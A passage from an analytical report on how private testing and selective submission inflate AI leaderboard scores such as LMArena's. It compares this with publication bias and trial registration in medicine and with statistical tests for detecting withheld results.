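If these are the usual 95% intervals, they extend about two standard errors each way, so the standard errors are about 14 and 10 points. By the formula above, those errors correspond to roughly 640 and 1,160 votes, far fewer than the 3,000 in LMArena's simulation. With errors that large, the scores of two identical models would differ by 14 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual.

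But the auditors argued that noise alone can separate identical models, and the overlapping intervals are consistent with that. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained 8.5 points over the average of the two copies, half the gap between them. A careful reader could see the uncertainty in the intervals but not in the ranks, because Arena no longer allowed ties between ranks in March 2026, according to Hays and colleagues.

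In the other experiment, the auditors submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists in Cohere's own selection, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them.

A gap of 38 points probably includes a real difference. If these scores had standard errors of about 12 points, similar to those of the smaller model, the gap between two equally good versions would have a standard error of 17 points, and 38 is more than twice that. The two scores also give a crude estimate of the true spread. Half the squared gap, 722, estimates the total variance. Subtracting 144 for sampling error leaves 578, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 24 points.

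This gap is close to the 25 points in the worked example above, but one pair is very weak evidence. The auditors also chose versions with different strengths, so the gap may be wider than between two typical finalists. The experiment shows that a company's final candidates can differ by enough to move it several places on the leaderboard, but not how much they typically differ.

### What fresh votes remove

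If Arena calculates a model's score only from votes cast after release, the expected luck falls to zero at once, because the developer could not use those votes to choose the variant. If it pools them with the earlier votes, the luck fades in proportion:

remaining luck ≈ original luck × early votes / (early votes + fresh votes)

Suppose the winner of 27 identical variants has 3,000 votes and a score that is 12.7 points too high because of luck. After 2,000 new votes, 60% of that excess remains, or 7.6 points. After another 25,000, only 1.3 points remain. LMArena is right that the bias disappears with continued testing, but whether it does so "quickly" depends on how many new votes arrive and whether the old ones still count toward the score.

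LMArena promised in 2025 to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Testing ten identical variants would not have triggered this label, although luck alone would raise the highest score by an expected 9.8 points if each variant received 3,000 votes. The April 2026 rules have no such threshold.

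The same remedy works for a benchmark with a fixed set of questions if the winner is scored on questions that were not used to select it. Xu and colleagues tested this on 14 benchmarks. They ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks, scored them again on the other half, and repeated this with 200 different splits. The top model's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 percentage points. Because each ranking used only half the tasks, luck had more influence than it would on the full benchmarks.

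For the full benchmarks, Xu and colleagues used resampling to estimate how much luck raised the winner's score. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks at random, found the winner on that set, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size, since this bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

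On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 models shared first place with 79.2%, and luck accounted for an estimated 0.9 points of that score. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The calculation covers only the models on the leaderboard, so it excludes any luck from variants that a developer tested and withheld.

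Collecting new votes does not remove an advantage that comes from appealing to the tastes of Arena's voters. If those voters like long, friendly, heavily formatted answers, new voters from the same population will like them too, and a variant that won partly on style will keep its higher score. The customised version of Llama 4 Maverick probably had this kind of advantage.

The formula extends to this case. Suppose the true spread of 25 points combines a spread of 20 in general quality (usefulness to people beyond Arena) with an independent spread of 15 in how well each variant suits Arena's voters. Their squares add up, since 400 plus 225 is 625. The best of 20 variants would then lead the average by 48 points, with 29 coming from general quality, 16 from suiting the voters and 3 from luck. These numbers are invented, and Arena's votes can't supply real ones because they record which answer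 someone preferred but not why. To estimate real ones, an outsider would need to compare the same variants on other tasks or with other groups of people.

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to the test. But Xu and colleagues point out that luck still affects scores on private benchmarks, because it comes from the limited number of questions.

### Which gains count as bias

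Luck is bias under any reasonable definition, because the published score overstates the model's true performance, but the size of the error depends on the comparison. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, distinguishes three definitions of the winner's curse and warns that they are not equivalent. One source of confusion is that the option with the highest measured score may not be the best one.

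In the example with 20 variants and a true spread of 25 points, the winner's measured score is on average 2.9 points above its own true score and 1.5 points above the true score of the best variant. These figures differ because the developer sometimes fails to pick the best variant, which lowers the true score of the chosen variant by an average of 1.4 points. That loss is small, so private testing works very well for choosing a product. For someone deciding whether to trust the published score, the relevant error is 2.9 points.

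If a company makes 20 candidates that differ in real quality and releases the best, its customers get that model, and the score should reflect its quality. Arena argues that a benchmark should help people find the best model, which is a good answer to the charge that a gain from real quality makes the score false.

The auditors' objection is stronger when readers compare companies. They simulated two developers, one that tested several variants privately and published the best, and another that submitted a single model. The first could rank higher even if its models were weaker on average. This problem comes from unequal opportunity, so it would remain even if every score were perfectly accurate. In that case, a customer choosing between the two released models should rely on the ranking, but an investor would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the first company generally builds better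 models.

Whether an advantage with Arena's voters counts as bias depends on what readers take the score to mean. The score correctly measures what those voters prefer, but it overstates how useful the model will be for other people and other work. Choosing variants by their Arena results makes this error larger, because the winner will tend to suit those voters unusually well. Most readers of a general leaderboard probably want to know how useful a model is more broadly. For them the advantage is a bias, and it could easily be larger than the bias from luck, since it does not shrink as votes accumulate.

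## What trial registration achieved in medicine

Outsiders can only estimate how much selective submission inflates Arena scores, because they cannot see the private results. Medical researchers have measured the equivalent distortion directly, because drug companies must send a regulator trial results even if they never publish them. Researchers have also studied whether trial registers, and the rules journals and governments attached to them, made the published record more accurate.

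### Antidepressant trials in two sets of records

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all of its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The FDA receives each trial's plan before the trial begins, so a company cannot hide a failed trial from it or quietly change the main measure of success. Anyone can read the FDA's reviews of approved drugs and compare them with the journal articles about the same trials.

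In 2008, Erick Turner and other researchers made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated it for 30 trials of four newer drugs.

The FDA judged half of the 74 older trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the trial's main measure. Journals reported nearly all of these accurately. Only four of the other 37 trials appeared in a journal with a conclusion that matched the FDA's. The remaining 33 either went unpublished or appeared in a form that conflicted with the FDA's review. Ioannidis (2008) pointed out in *Effectiveness of antidepressants* that a doctor who relied on journals would have seen almost nothing but successes.

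Turner and his co-authors express a drug's benefit as an effect size, which is the average difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. For the older drugs, the effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records. If the standard deviation were 8 points on a symptom scale, the benefit would be 3.3 points in the journals and 2.5 in the FDA's records.

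| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 12 | 4 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Trials that were not positive | 37 | 15 |
| Of these, reported accurately in a journal | 4 (11%) | 7 (47%) |
| Effect size in FDA records | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 (32%) | 0.05 (21%) |

Eight unfavourable trials of the newer drugs were still not accurately reported. Six went unpublished, five of them trials of vilazodone. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a paper that combined them and reported a significant benefit. That paper did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues combined the same two trials using the FDA's figures, the effect size was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

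This is strong evidence of bias because it compares two accounts of the same trials. The researchers could count the missing results, whereas statistical tests such as funnel plots can only suggest that results are missing. The comparison covers only benefits, but the group had earlier found that journals often reported serious side effects incompletely too.

The evidence that inflation fell by half is weaker. Four drugs are a small sample, and the result depends on which doses the analysis includes. If it includes only doses that the FDA unambiguously approved, the newer drugs show no inflation. But the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so this version leaves out many of the failures that a company might want to hide.

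The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. New rules, lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants came within a few years of one another, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved substantially without the rules.

### The journal editors' rule

The United States opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents leading medical journals, announced that its members would publish a trial only if the investigators had registered it in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and Turner and colleagues report that the registration rate rose by 73% over five months that year.

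Nobody knows at the start how a trial will turn out, so the rule requires a company to register any trial it might want to publish if it succeeds. Each entry lists the trial's primary outcome, which is the main measure of success, and its secondary outcomes, so readers can look for switched outcomes as well as missing trials.

Trials of the newer antidepressants offer some evidence that registration reduces selective publication. Turner and colleagues list a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 were published in a journal in some form. Six of the eight trials without a number were not published. Among the trials with unfavourable results, journals published all eight that were registered but only one of the seven that were not. Registration may not be the cause, however. The unregistered trials may have been older, and a company that had already decided to publish a trial had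 a reason to register it late.

The change was larger in heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, two (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

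Unpublished trials probably do not explain the drop, because large trials of this kind are nearly always published. Kaplan and Irvin suspect outcome switching. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not identify a primary outcome, so their authors could have emphasised whichever measure did best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their investigators had been free to present that measure as the main one, 12 to 14 of the later trials (48% to 56%) would have looked positive, which is close to the earlier rate. Switching could therefore account for the whole difference, but these figures do not show that the earlier investigators did it.

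Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. It is harder for a new drug to beat an effective treatment than a placebo, but the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%. Companies helped pay for or supply nearly all of the later trials, which would normally make favourable results more likely.

A change in what the trials measured doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. About half of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of arteries, which are easier to change than the number of heart attacks or deaths. Only four of the later trials did. But among trials whose primary outcome was illness or death, 7 of 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

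Two other facts weaken the case for registration as the explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received funding before 2000, when the register opened, so investigators must have registered many of them after they were under way. And the number of trials that found fewer deaths from all causes fell from five to one. That drop could be chance. If it is real, something other than registration probably contributed, because a count of all deaths leaves little room for reinterpretation. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show cause. Registration probably explains some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but how much is unknown.

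### Whether journals check for switched outcomes

Registering an outcome prevents switching only if someone compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a reporting guideline that allows investigators to change outcomes if they say so in the paper, so the team counted only undeclared changes as errors.

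Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one error. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that were not labeled as new, more than five per trial.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
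|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The 87% figure overstates the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. Thirteen trials (19%) did not report a planned primary outcome anywhere in the paper. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which rejected every letter, had the best record on primary outcomes.

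Goldacre and colleagues checked each paper against its plan in detail, so their counts of discrepancies are reliable. They admit two coding mistakes among 756 discrepancies. But they have no comparable figures from before 2005, so switching may have become less common since then. They also did not test whether the changes made treatments look better. They cite a review of earlier studies, which found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could judge its effect.

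Later trials had similar problems. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the results on the register and those in the paper for 74% of late-stage trials in high-impact journals. Registration allowed outsiders to detect misreporting but did not end it.

### The law that requires results

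The editors' rule does not bind a company that decides not to publish. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov whether or not a journal publishes them. Results are due one year after researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. Sponsors must also register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains.

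It was unclear which trials the law covered until a detailed government rule took effect in 2017. Under that rule, the FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the whole register in September 2019. By then, 4,209 trials were due to report under the new rule. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%) and on time or late for 2,686 (64%). The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31%.

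These figures are reliable because the study included every trial whose results were due, according to public data. The study could not show how many results sponsors would have posted without the law. It also did not examine whether the missing results were less favourable than the posted ones, so we cannot infer the size of the bias from the 64% compliance rate.

British universities give a rough idea of what happens without a legal duty to report results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90% of the universities' trials with results due had none on the US register. The US law covered only four of the due trials. The World Health Organization recommends posting results regardless of the law, but only 26 of the due trials met its standard. Some universities may have published their results elsewhere, in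 which case the contrast with the American figures exaggerates the effect of the law.

Sponsors complied much better when they were seeking approval for a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) covers drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials before the law and for all 41 after it. Of the 29 unfavourable trials before the law, 10 went unpublished and journals presented another seven misleadingly. All six unfavourable trials after the law were published, one of them misleadingly.

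Six trials are too few to show that the problem had gone. Of the 41 later trials, 35 were positive, which suggests that the sample left out many failures. Turner and colleagues warn that researchers often label a trial "pivotal", meaning that it supported an approval, after it has already succeeded.

### Compliance in 2025 and 2026

Many trials still have no posted results. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. That is somewhat better than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, although the two analyses may have used different definitions. Sponsors also still post results late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the average time to posting exceeded one year for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024.

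On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily with the existing rules. If a sponsor ignores a reminder, the agency can send a preliminary notice, then a formal notice, and finally impose a fine. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, count 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA sent formal letters to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). DeVito and colleagues knew of no fines up to 2019, and Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, found none in the five years to April 2026.

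The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write about FDA law, reply that most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. Government-sponsored trials also have a poor reporting record, which supports their explanation because a public agency has no share price to protect. But carelessness can still bias the record if people are more careful about reporting favourable results.

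Europe has a similar one-year deadline and similar difficulty enforcing it. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that sponsors in France had posted results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021, but for only 21% of public-sector ones. The public hospitals of Greater Paris have promised to post results for all their trials by 2028.

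### Journals that accept studies before the results exist

Even with registers, editors and authors can still prefer a positive result once they see it, so one source of publication bias remains. In a registered report, the journal reviews the research question and method before the researchers collect data. If the plan is good enough, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan.

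Psychologists have used registered reports more than medical researchers have. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers chose which format to use, so the two groups may differ in other ways. They might use registered reports to test ideas they doubt, or to repeat earlier studies whose results look suspicious. Scheel and colleagues therefore call reduced bias a plausible explanation, but do not attribute the whole gap to it.

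Even without the comparison, 96% is implausibly high. Researchers commonly plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study met that standard, about 80% of results would be positive. A complete and honest record could reach 96% only if psychologists almost never tested a false hypothesis and ran much larger studies than they usually do.

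More than 300 journals offered registered reports by late 2021, according to Turner and colleagues, but few major medical journals were among them. Registered reports are a bigger commitment for a journal than registration, since editors must give up the chance to reject a study because its result is dull.

### The conditions for registration to work

Trial registration has worked best where someone could withhold something sponsors wanted. Journals could refuse to publish a paper, much as a leaderboard could refuse to list a model, and the FDA could refuse to approve a drug. Neither had to prove that the sponsor had done anything wrong before refusing. To impose a fine, however, the FDA must first open a case, and it has rarely opened one.

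Formal notices seem to work when the FDA sends them. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, found that they usually led the sponsor to comply. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties lists a response letter for each of the six notices sent from 2021 to 2024. UAEM adds that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, can withhold grants from those who fail to report. This threat could work better against universities, which depend on grants and have no drug awaiting approval.

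The register must also be complete. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a full list. They give no registry number for any of vilazodone's five unpublished trials, so a doctor searching only the public register would probably not have known about them. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the reporting law does not apply to most of them. The law exempts, among others, the first small trials of a new drug and early tests of whether a medical device is workable.

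Someone then has to check the entries, and some checks take more work than others. Software can find overdue results from the dates on the register. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford runs a public website that does this, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. Finding switched outcomes took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, because they had to read the plan and compare it with the paper.

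## Looking for signs of withheld results

Researchers could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a complete list. Outsiders rarely have such a list, so statisticians have developed tests that use only the published results and look for patterns that withholding would cause. Most of these tests need many studies of the same effect, which a leaderboard doesn't provide. But on a leaderboard like Arena, votes keep arriving after a model's launch, and researchers can use them to check whether its first score was too high.

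### Funnel plots and the tests built on them

A funnel plot is a graph with one point for each study of the same effect. The horizontal axis shows the effect each study found, and the vertical axis shows its standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Large studies cluster near the average. Small ones scatter widely but should fall equally on both sides, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If researchers withhold small studies with disappointing results, one of the bottom corners will be nearly empty.

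Suppose a drug's true benefit is 1 point on a symptom scale. Large trials with a standard error of 0.5 will mostly find a benefit between 0 and 2 points, and small trials with a standard error of 2 will mostly find one between −3 and 5. The drug's maker publishes every large trial but only the small trials that find a benefit above 2 points. The published large trials will still average 1 point, but the published small ones will average 3.3.

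Egger's regression tests for this kind of pattern by fitting a straight line to the points:

effect = a + b × standard error

If small and large studies find the same effect on average, b should be close to zero. In the example, the average effect rises by 2.3 points as the standard error rises by 1.5, so b is about 1.5. The test's p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if the true slope were zero. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Some also use a, the predicted effect in a perfectly precise study, as a corrected estimate. Here a is 0.2, well below the true benefit of 1 point, so the correction goes too far.

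Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing. The software removes the most extreme studies from the crowded side of the plot until it is symmetrical, and recalculates the average. It then puts those studies back and adds a mirror image of each one to stand for a missing study. The corrected estimate is the average of all the points, real and added.

A funnel plot can be lopsided even when no results have been withheld. Small trials may enrol sicker patients, who benefit more from treatment, while large trials recruit from the general population. An unsuitable measure of the effect can also make the plot lopsided.

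A funnel plot can look symmetrical even when results are missing. In *Z-Curve Plot*, Bartoš and Schimmack (2025) simulated 300 studies with an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. They gave each study that was negative or not statistically significant a 50% chance of going unpublished, which removed 118 studies. The average effect in the remaining 182 rose to 0.36, but the funnel plot showed no clear asymmetry and Egger's test gave a p-value of 0.21. They explain that the gaps were hard to see because they were spread over the whole width and height of the plot.

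### Tests that use significance thresholds

The p-curve is a histogram of the significant p-values (those below 0.05) in a set of studies. If there is no real effect, all p-values are equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones will fall below 0.01 and another fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. A real effect makes small p-values more common. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 74% of the significant p-values would be below 0.01 and only 3% between 0.04 and 0.05.

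A cluster of p-values just below 0.05 suggests p-hacking, which means trying different analyses or collecting more data until a result becomes significant. Rounding can also produce bumps, and Faridani (2026) warns in *When is p-hacking detectable?* that these can cause false alarms. The p-curve can help show whether a set of published successes reflects a real effect, but it leaves out non-significant results, so it can't show how many failures are missing.

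*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of p-hacking. In slow p-hacking, a researcher makes many small changes to an analysis, and the result usually ends up just past the significance threshold. In fast p-hacking, the researcher repeats the whole experiment, and the new result can land anywhere. Private testing is more like fast p-hacking because each variant receives a new set of votes. Even if leaderboards had a significance threshold, private testing would therefore be unlikely to produce a cluster of results just past it.

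A selection model estimates the average effect and the amount of withholding together. A simple version assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve and that non-significant results are less likely to be published than significant ones. The software finds the bell curve and the publication probability that best fit the published results, and the centre of that curve is the corrected average.

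In Bartoš and Schimmack's simulation, a selection model estimated an average effect of 0.31, close to the true 0.30. However, the model assumed the same publication rule that they had used to remove the studies, and nobody knows that rule with real data.

They also re-examined a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies) of 37 trials testing whether people change their behaviour when they learn how they compare with others. The average effect was 0.17. Egger's test showed no sign of publication bias, and the original authors considered such bias unlikely. The simple selection model showed no sign of it either.

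But Bartoš and Schimmack noticed that results below zero were suspiciously rare, whether or not they were significant. When they combined several models, including some that accounted for this pattern, the average effect fell to −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.06. The correction depended almost entirely on which rules for publishing results the models included.

### Studies of people working with AI

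These tests are most useful for a large collection of studies that ask the same question. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which AI agents search for, read and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. The agents add new papers as they appear, and by October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers.

The meta-analysis compares the performance of people using AI with that of people alone, and with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever is stronger. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

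| Comparison | Experiments | Average difference | Egger's p-value | Studies added by trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 451 | +0.53 | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Person with AI against the stronger of the two alone | 54 | −0.35 | 0.098 | 0 |

In the comparison with people alone, smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI. This may be because researchers did not publish small experiments in which AI failed to help, or because small experiments used different tasks or participants. The second explanation is plausible because about 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Trim-and-fill added no studies, but Vaccaro and colleagues rightly say that this does not settle whether results were withheld.

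The tests found no clear asymmetry in the other comparison, but 54 experiments may be too few to reveal one. The authors were concerned that researchers would be more likely to publish experiments in which people and AI together beat both alone. If so, the true average is lower than −0.35, and the withheld results would strengthen the conclusion that the combination falls short.

The meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it leaves out preprints, working papers and theses, where disappointing results may be more common. The agents could collect these too and compare their average effect with that of the peer-reviewed papers, which would be a more direct check than a funnel plot.

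### Why these tests fail on a leaderboard

Arena publishes one score per model, and models differ in true quality, so a funnel plot of the scores would mix hundreds of different effects. Arena reports that the average score of the leading models on its text board has risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. Luck from private testing might add 10 or 20 points to a score, which would not be visible among differences that large.

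The scores of new models are also about equally precise. Their standard errors range from about 11 points at 1,000 votes to 6 points at 3,000, so Egger's regression has little variation in precision to use. Older models differ more in their vote counts, but Arena shows leading models more often, so models with high scores tend to have smaller standard errors. This would tilt the funnel plot even if nobody withheld results. The tilt could also hide real bias, because withholding tilts the plot in the opposite direction.

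Arena has no significance threshold, so the p-curve and the usual selection models don't apply. It lists a public model whether or not the model beats its rivals. A developer might keep testing variants until one beat the current leader, which would create a threshold of sorts. But the leader's score keeps changing, so the number of models would not jump at any one score.

A better test of the published scores would not necessarily help, because some selective reporting leaves no trace in them. Faridani proves this with a simple example. A researcher measures the same effect twice and reports the larger result. Suppose that the sampling error of each measurement and the true effects across the field all follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Each reported result is then

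Z₁ + max(Z₂, Z₃)

where Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ are independent draws from the same bell curve. Z₁ is the true effect, and max(Z₂, Z₃) is the larger of the two sampling errors.

In another hypothetical field, researchers measure each effect once and always report the result. The true effect is max(Z₂, Z₃) and the sampling error is Z₁. Each result is again Z₁ + max(Z₂, Z₃), so the published results of the two fields have exactly the same distribution. No test of those results could distinguish the honest field from the dishonest one, however many results there were.

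The same argument works for k measurements whose errors have correlation ρ. Selection leaves no trace if the true effects vary enough, which means that they include an independent bell-shaped component with a variance of at least

(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

times the variance of the sampling error. For 27 identical variants with independent errors, this comes to 0.96. At 3,000 votes each, selection would be undetectable if the bell-shaped part of the differences between models had a standard deviation of at least 6.2 points. The top 20 models alone covered a range of 56 points in March 2026, so Arena probably meets this condition easily.

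Some selective reporting is visible in the distribution of results. If researchers take a second measurement only when the first is not significant, the number of results jumps at the significance threshold. Honest reporting can't produce this jump because sampling error smooths the distribution.

Faridani designed a test that, with enough data, will find every kind of selective reporting that can be detected from the distribution of results. It found distortions in a set of 19,155 test statistics from leading economics journals but none in a set of 17,680 from large medical trials. The medical result is reassuring, but it does not rule out kinds of selective reporting that the test cannot detect.

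Researchers cannot use the published results to put an upper limit on the harm either, unless they make strong assumptions about how the selection worked. In another of Faridani's examples, a journal is more likely to publish a result if the true effect is probably positive. A third of the true effects behind the published results are negative, yet the results look exactly like those of a field in which every effect is positive.

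Outsiders need more than the published scores to tell whether results were withheld. If they can't get more, they can still calculate how many hidden variants a model's lead would survive, as Yang and Chen (2026) do in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*

### Checks that suit a leaderboard

Four checks could reveal private testing or its effects.

| Check | Data needed | Does Arena provide it? |
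|---|---|---|
| Count anonymous labels | A large sample of battles | Yes, to anyone who votes often enough |
| Compare a submission log with the published scores | Every variant's developer, test dates, votes and score | No |
| Retest the public version | New battles with the released model | Only when Arena chooses to run them |
| Compare votes from before and after release | Each model's battles, with dates | Only in part |

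Singh and colleagues found Meta's 27 variants by counting labels. If a variant stays on the site for the minimum of 1,000 votes, an auditor who casts 0.3% of the site's votes will see it three times on average, and has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The auditor would miss more of the variants that developers withdraw early.

Totals for the whole site are much less informative. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 400 public models and more than 300 pre-release tests, which is less than one private test per public model. But the average can be that low even if one company tests dozens of variants and most test none. Label counts also contain no scores, so they can't show how much a developer gained.

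Comparing a log with the published scores is the closest equivalent to the antidepressant comparison. A complete log would show how often developers released their top-scoring variant and how far apart the candidates' scores were.

Arena publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its votes, so it says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Outsiders can use these to check how Arena turns votes into scores, but not to find which scores are missing. Arena has also released the full history of its leaderboards, but this omits unpublished results, just as medical journals omit trial results found only in the FDA's files.

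Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (*MS MARCO*, 2021) used the public submission log of MS MARCO, a benchmark for search systems, to check whether research groups had reached the top of its document-ranking leaderboard by submitting many times. The three institutions with the most submissions had made 12, 11 and 7, but the top system came from an institution that had made only two.

The organisers had also kept back 45 queries that did not count towards the public ranking. If the leader had been tuned to the public queries, it should have done much worse on these. Craswell and colleagues found that it typically ranked between third and sixth, depending on the scoring method, and concluded that overfitting alone did not explain its lead. That seems right, although 45 queries are too few to separate systems of similar quality.

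Retesting the public version of a model can reveal that the developer released a different model from the one it tested, or that luck raised the original score. If the original test and the retest each have 3,000 votes, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 9 points. A single retest can therefore detect a large substitution, such as the one involving Llama 4 Maverick, but not the roughly 13 points that luck would add to the best score among 27 identical variants.

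Outsiders can run a released model on other benchmarks, but only Arena can arrange enough new battles to give it a new Arena score. A lower score on the retest might also come from a difference in hosting or settings. In September 2025, Arena listed versions of one image model separately because different companies hosted them, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### Comparing votes from before and after release

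The fourth check uses votes that the developer could not have seen when it chose its variant. For each privately tested model, an analyst calculates one score from votes cast before release and another from votes cast after. If luck raised the earlier scores, the later ones should be lower on average.

With 3,000 votes in each period, each score has a standard error of 6.3 points. The error in the difference is

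√(6.3² + 6.3²) ≈ 9 points

The score of the best of 27 identical variants should fall by 12.7 points on average. But a fall must be about 18 points, or two standard errors, to stand out from chance, and this model's score would fall that far only about a quarter of the time. The test is therefore too weak to judge a single model.

Averaging over 20 models reduces the error to 9/√20, or about 2 points, so an average fall of more than 4 points would be distinguishable from chance. The number of models needed for the test depends on how much the variants truly differ, because chance has less effect on which variant is picked when the differences are larger. The table assumes that each developer picked the best of 27 variants, with 3,000 votes before release and 3,000 after.

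| True spread between variants, in points | Expected fall, in points | Models needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 14 |
| 25 | 3.1 | 65 |

Most companies probably test fewer than 27 variants, so the real falls in score would be smaller and the test would need more models to detect them. With fewer votes before release, the expected falls would be larger, but each score would be less precise.

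Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to selection, and averaging across models does not remove the effect of a change that affects them all. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it had inserted into ordinary single-model chats. These battles tend to have longer and harder prompts. Arena had also changed its vote filters in January and warned that scores based on few votes might move more than others.

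A comparison group can address much of this problem. The analyst could take models that entered Arena only after their public release and compare their early votes with their later ones over the same dates. Suppose 20 privately tested models fall by an average of 7 points and 20 comparison models fall by an average of 2. If each average has a standard error of 2 points, the 5-point difference has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. This would be suggestive but not conclusive, and a larger sample would be worth collecting.

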